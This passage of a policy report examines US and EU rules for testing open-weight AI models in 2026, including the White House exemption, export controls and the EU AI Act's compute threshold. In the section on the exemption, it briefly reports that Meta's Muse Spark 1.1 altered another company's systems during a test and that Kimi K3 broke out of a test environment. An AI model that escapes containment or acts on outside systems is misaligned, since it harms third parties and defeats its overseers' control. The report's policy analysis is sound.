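OpenAI then delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as proof that the programme is voluntary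 in name only. A company may decline a test, but it now knows that the government can take a model off the market by other means.

The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, yet it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to secret rules and unchecked discretion. It fears, for example, that officials could clear one company's model and hold up a competitor's for political reasons. The evidence that the government pressured OpenAI is strong, since the company itself said it had changed its launch at the government's request. The evidence of a permanent licensing system is weaker, since it consists of two cases in one month.

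The suspension was possible only because both models were closed. A similar order could not have stopped people from running published weights.

### The August testing framework

On August 4, officials described the testing framework to leading AI companies at a closed White House meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, according to people familiar with the plan, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing before release. Executives told Ramkumar that refusing would be risky, especially if someone found a problem later.

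Before Muse Wonder, Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. A model that competes with GPT-6 Astra on general tests could also be state of the art at hacking, but a general index can't show whether it is. The framework's definition is also loose enough that a company and the government could interpret it differently.

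Early reports differed over foreign open-weight models. Ramkumar's report and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) described an exemption for American open models. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, that the White House had told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. Taiwan's UDN repeated this in *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

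The reports are consistent if the programme covers only models that are both American and closed, since a Chinese open-weight model is neither. Bloomberg's sources also confirmed directly that such models fall outside it. Foreign open models are therefore exempt, as far as anyone outside the process can tell. Some doubt remains because the programme's text is secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published it and that its coverage was unclear.

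According to Xinhua, open-weight models that start out exempt might have to undergo review after a breakthrough in ability, but nobody has published what would count as a breakthrough. For an American developer's model, the review could prevent something only if the government identified the breakthrough before the developer published the weights.

### The administration's reasons for exempting open weights

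At a security conference in Las Vegas, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the clearest public account of the administration's thinking. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He wanted a flexible framework and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it took effect.

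The warning that rules would quickly become outdated is an argument for keeping all testing voluntary. It doesn't explain why only closed developers should submit their models, since rules for closed models would become outdated just as quickly. The wish to support American open models is a better explanation, because a month's wait before every release could hurt a small company that competes with free Chinese models.

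Supporters of that position also fear that restrictions would change where open models come from without reducing their use. An article in Just Security argues that universities, start-ups and most governments cannot afford to build frontier models or rely entirely on closed ones, so they would turn to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. That is a serious objection to a ban, but a short test is a much smaller burden.

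Politics probably also had some influence. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. According to an essay in Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed a letter warning against broad restrictions. The decision also came less than two months before Trump was due to host Xi Jinping, though no official has publicly said the summit affected it.

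### Whether the exemption makes sense

MacCarthy thinks the campaign succeeded too well. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from a safety review that applies to closed ones. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test by the firm Irregular, a configuration error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, weeks after releasing the model through its API. Under the exemption for open models, Meta could publish the next version without any government test.

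Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might fall outside the programme too, which weakens the example, but the principle does not depend on Meta. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 reportedly broke out of a test environment, though without entering anyone else's systems, so this kind of behaviour is not confined to closed models.

A test before release prevents more harm for an open model than for an equally dangerous closed one. Suppose a model would cause harm *h* per month of dangerous use, and that without a test people would discover the problem *t* months after release. The developer of a closed model could block the dangerous use at that point, so a test before release would prevent harm of *h* × *t*. Copies of an open model would remain in use for their whole useful life of *T* months, so the test would prevent *h* × *T*. If discovery takes two months and the model stays useful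 for 24, the test prevents twelve times as much harm for the open model.

That calculation supports MacCarthy only if the two models are about equally dangerous. The strongest closed models are months ahead in hacking, and the government may have limited staff for testing, so it is reasonable to test them first. A rule based on ability would do this without mentioning open weights, since it would cover GPT-6 Astra and leave out Muse Glimmer. As reported, the framework exempts any open model, however capable, so a company that published a frontier model could avoid a test it would face for selling access to the same model.

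Opponents of testing also argue that a safety review of an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its refusals. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, though it is harder under the developer's supervision. A better answer is that testers can remove the refusals themselves before they measure the model's ability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The government still examines some open models despite the exemption. CAISI and its British counterpart assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A test after publication can show defenders what to prepare for. It may be the only test available for a Chinese model, because the American government cannot make Moonshot submit its weights in advance. The exemption is hardest to defend for American open developers, because a test before publication could lead them to withhold the weights.

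### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. It left out models whose weights were public. This followed normal practice, since export law generally does not control information that is already public, and officials cannot in practice license the export of a file that anyone can download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule and promised a new one, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described several quite different forms that the replacement might take.

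Controls can work before publication. The government could require a licence before an American company puts a particular model's weights online, and in June it showed how quickly it can act. But such an order would raise a First Amendment question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The precedent might not apply to weights, because they are numbers that a training process produces rather than code that programmers write and read, and no court has settled the matter.

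According to an article in Just Security, a licence that let only approved foreigners download a model would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. The same controls would do little about misuse inside the United States, so they would be more useful against a rival's army than against domestic criminals.

Once weights are published, the only option left is to make them harder to obtain and run. Khawam argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". MacCarthy says American law has some reach over platforms that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that rent out the computers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most people who use a very large open model depend on one or the other.

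Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop honest American companies but not criminals abroad, who would download the files anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where most people would not look for them.

Both are partly right, and which is closer depends on the model's size. A lone amateur would have trouble running Kimi K3 without renting computers, which cloud companies could refuse to provide, but a criminal group could buy the hardware or rent it in another country. A ban would reduce casual misuse of the largest models and delay some serious attackers. It would do almost nothing about a small model like Muse Glimmer, which needs far less memory.

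American law does not reach Chinese developers and hosts, so MacCarthy wants China's cooperation. He suggests making compliance with American safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. The present exemption gives up that bargaining power. His proposal would affect companies that want American customers but would have much less influence on one that simply put its model's weights online.

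### Discouraging the use of Chinese models

American officials have focused more on who uses Chinese models than on what those models can do. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report from July, lists purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings among the options short of a ban. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if a company had stolen American work through distillation.

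By November officials were discussing a milder measure. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

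It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials had not yet punished or restricted any Chinese AI company. Two Republican House committee chairmen were investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, over their use of Chinese models. Reuters reported in September that the government itself used an Alibaba model on a federal website to help people search proposed regulations.

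Disclosure might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, because some companies would switch to avoid bad publicity. It would also let customers ask where their data goes. But it has almost no bearing on whether a model is too capable to publish. Capability thresholds are not meant to stop a travel company from answering customers with Qwen, and a criminal who uses Kimi to break into a hospital's network will not disclose it.

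The plan could still change which weights companies release. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, by number of tokens, were Chinese. If disclosure drove some users away from those models, American developers would have a larger market for open models and more reason to publish them.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from these two duties, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale.

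This limit follows from the purpose of the exemption. Someone who publishes a model's weights and describes its design has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain, so requiring the documentation too would add little. Publication does not similarly reduce the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so a developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents whether or not the weights are public.

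The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the amount of computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion, would cross it at about 40 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Kimi K3 has probably crossed the line, while Muse Spark Open could be on either side. The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal. Constantin concludes that the exemption stops about where frontier releases begin.

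Kitson writes that Meta's strategy fits the European exemption. That may be true of Muse Glimmer, which is small and has an Apache licence. It is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, even if that model falls below the computing threshold, because the Muse Model License restricts use and sets separate terms for large companies. The Act requires a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model freely, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with either kind of term.

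Meta has also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but its legal duties still apply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gives Meta a reason to test a model properly before release. The threat of a fine would have less effect on a company with no European business, and a fine would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

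The European approach avoids the main weakness of the American exemption because developers cannot escape the duty to test by publishing their weights. Its computing threshold is easy to check but is a weakness of its own, because the amount of computation is only loosely related to danger and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model, perhaps after its weights were published.

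### What was changing in December 2026

The American rules were still changing at the end of 2026. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls. Officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Independent committees of their boards should aim to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

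Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, regularly publish weights, so the accord may bring outside scrutiny to open developers that the August framework leaves out. But the accord's published goals concern models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor who checked only this could approve a company's controls without asking whether a particular model was safe to publish. The accord also has no effect on Chinese developers.

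Congress may write binding rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require more reporting of safety incidents. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, open or closed, with public disclosure and court review.

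Pressure for a harder line on China was growing at the same time, including calls for stricter controls on chip sales. Neither this pressure nor the election had yet changed the exemption that Jensen Huang, who led the July letter for open weights, and others had campaigned for. In early December, no American rule required developers to have a model tested before publishing its weights.
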